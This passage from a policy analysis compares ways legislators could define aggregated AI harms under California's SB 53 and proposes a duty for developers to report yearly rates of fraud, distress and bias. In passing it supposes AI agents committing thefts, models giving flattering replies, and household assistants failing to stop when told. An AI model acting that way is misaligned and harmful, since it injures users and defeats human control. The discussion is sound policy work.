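| "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Adds the 300-day scam; probably not the 30 agents | Could combine injuries from a pattern of replies, if the conduct is listed | Nothing | Vague about where a course of conduct ends |
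| A total over any 12 months | Adds the 300-day scam and the 30 agents | Combines all injuries in a year, if the conduct is listed | Nothing | Hard to tally; some over-reporting by the most popular products |
| Unchanged definition, plus a duty to monitor | Estimates of losses, including scams that people direct | Rates of distress and of harmful replies for each version | Tests for biased decisions | Privacy, expense and disputed measurements |

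"Related" has the least certain meaning of these words. The 30 agents have different owners and different victims, but the same model made all the thefts possible. A court could decide that this makes the thefts related, but then nearly everything a model did would be related. Legislators could limit the word to incidents that have the same root cause and occur within 12 months. DORA has a similar rule for banks, with a shorter period. The 30 agents' thefts would then count together only if, for example, the agents had all exploited the same missing safeguard.

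"Scheme" fits organized fraud best because it covers one operation with many victims but excludes unconnected people who use the same tool. "Course of conduct" is riskier because a lawyer could describe two years of flattering replies to 100 million users as a single course of conduct by the model, which would make the product itself count as one incident. Legislators who mainly care about fraud could restore "scheme" and leave out "course of conduct".

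The 12-month total specifies the time period most clearly and doesn't require the harms to be connected. It is less likely to overwhelm regulators than it sounds, as long as the law keeps its list of covered conduct. A model that committed a billion dollars of unsupervised thefts in a year would alarm most people even if the thefts were unrelated. The clause on evading control could cause problems, however, if a court read it to include every case in which a household assistant failed to stop when told. A very popular product could then pass the casualty threshold even if such failures were extremely rare. A 12-month total would also require the developer to count thefts it may never hear about.

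Legislators would have to remove or extend the list of conduct to cover more mental health harms. If they removed it, a 12-month total would cover all 200 deaths in 200 homes, as long as the model materially contributed to them. The total would also cover the ladder and recipe cases, but probably still not biased hiring.

### A separate duty to monitor

Legislators could instead keep the definition of catastrophic risk narrow and require large developers to measure harm across their users. Each year, a developer might publish an estimate of losses from fraud involving its model, the share of conversations in which the model responded badly to someone in distress, and its bias test results. This requirement would have no casualty threshold, so nobody would need to decide whether the harms formed one incident or amounted to a catastrophe.

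The governor's working group recommended something similar. It favored a reporting system that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, because the combination "maximally grows the evidence base". SB 53 adopted that structure but applied it only to critical safety incidents.

Annual rates for each version of a model would be more useful than reports on individual users, and wouldn't identify anyone. If OpenAI had to file a report on each of the roughly 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the Office of Emergency Services could never read all the reports, which would contain extremely private information.

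Developers could easily manipulate the numbers. If a developer made its detection software half as sensitive, its reported rate of distress would fall by about half, even though its users were just as distressed. A law could require common definitions and let outside auditors check a sample of conversations under strict privacy rules. It should penalize developers for false or missing figures but not for high ones, because a developer that faces a fine for finding harm will look less carefully.

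A monitoring law would also work better if it gave a permanent agency the power to demand records, because someone has to investigate what the figures show. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the AI Incident Database has collected roughly 1,600 incidents and says that, as far as its author can tell, nobody with the power to demand answers has investigated any of them. It also describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government set up in 2022 to study major hacks. The board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute, and officials dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the governor's report, told CalMatters that the effect of SB 53 will depend heavily on how the state implements and enforces it.

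Critics could fairly object that a table of harms doesn't require anyone to reduce them. SB 53 has the same limitation, because it relies on publicity. Wiener expects few developers to admit that they have no safety policy, since the public would react badly. A developer might be just as reluctant to publish a rising rate of psychosis among its users. Regulators and injured users could also cite the figures in court.

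If the FRONTIER Act passed in its current form, a state would have to draft such a duty carefully. A requirement to report individual deaths could look like the incident reporting that the bill reserves to the federal government. A requirement to report yearly rates of fraud or distress would be easier to defend, because those rates don't describe particular incidents and aren't about catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.
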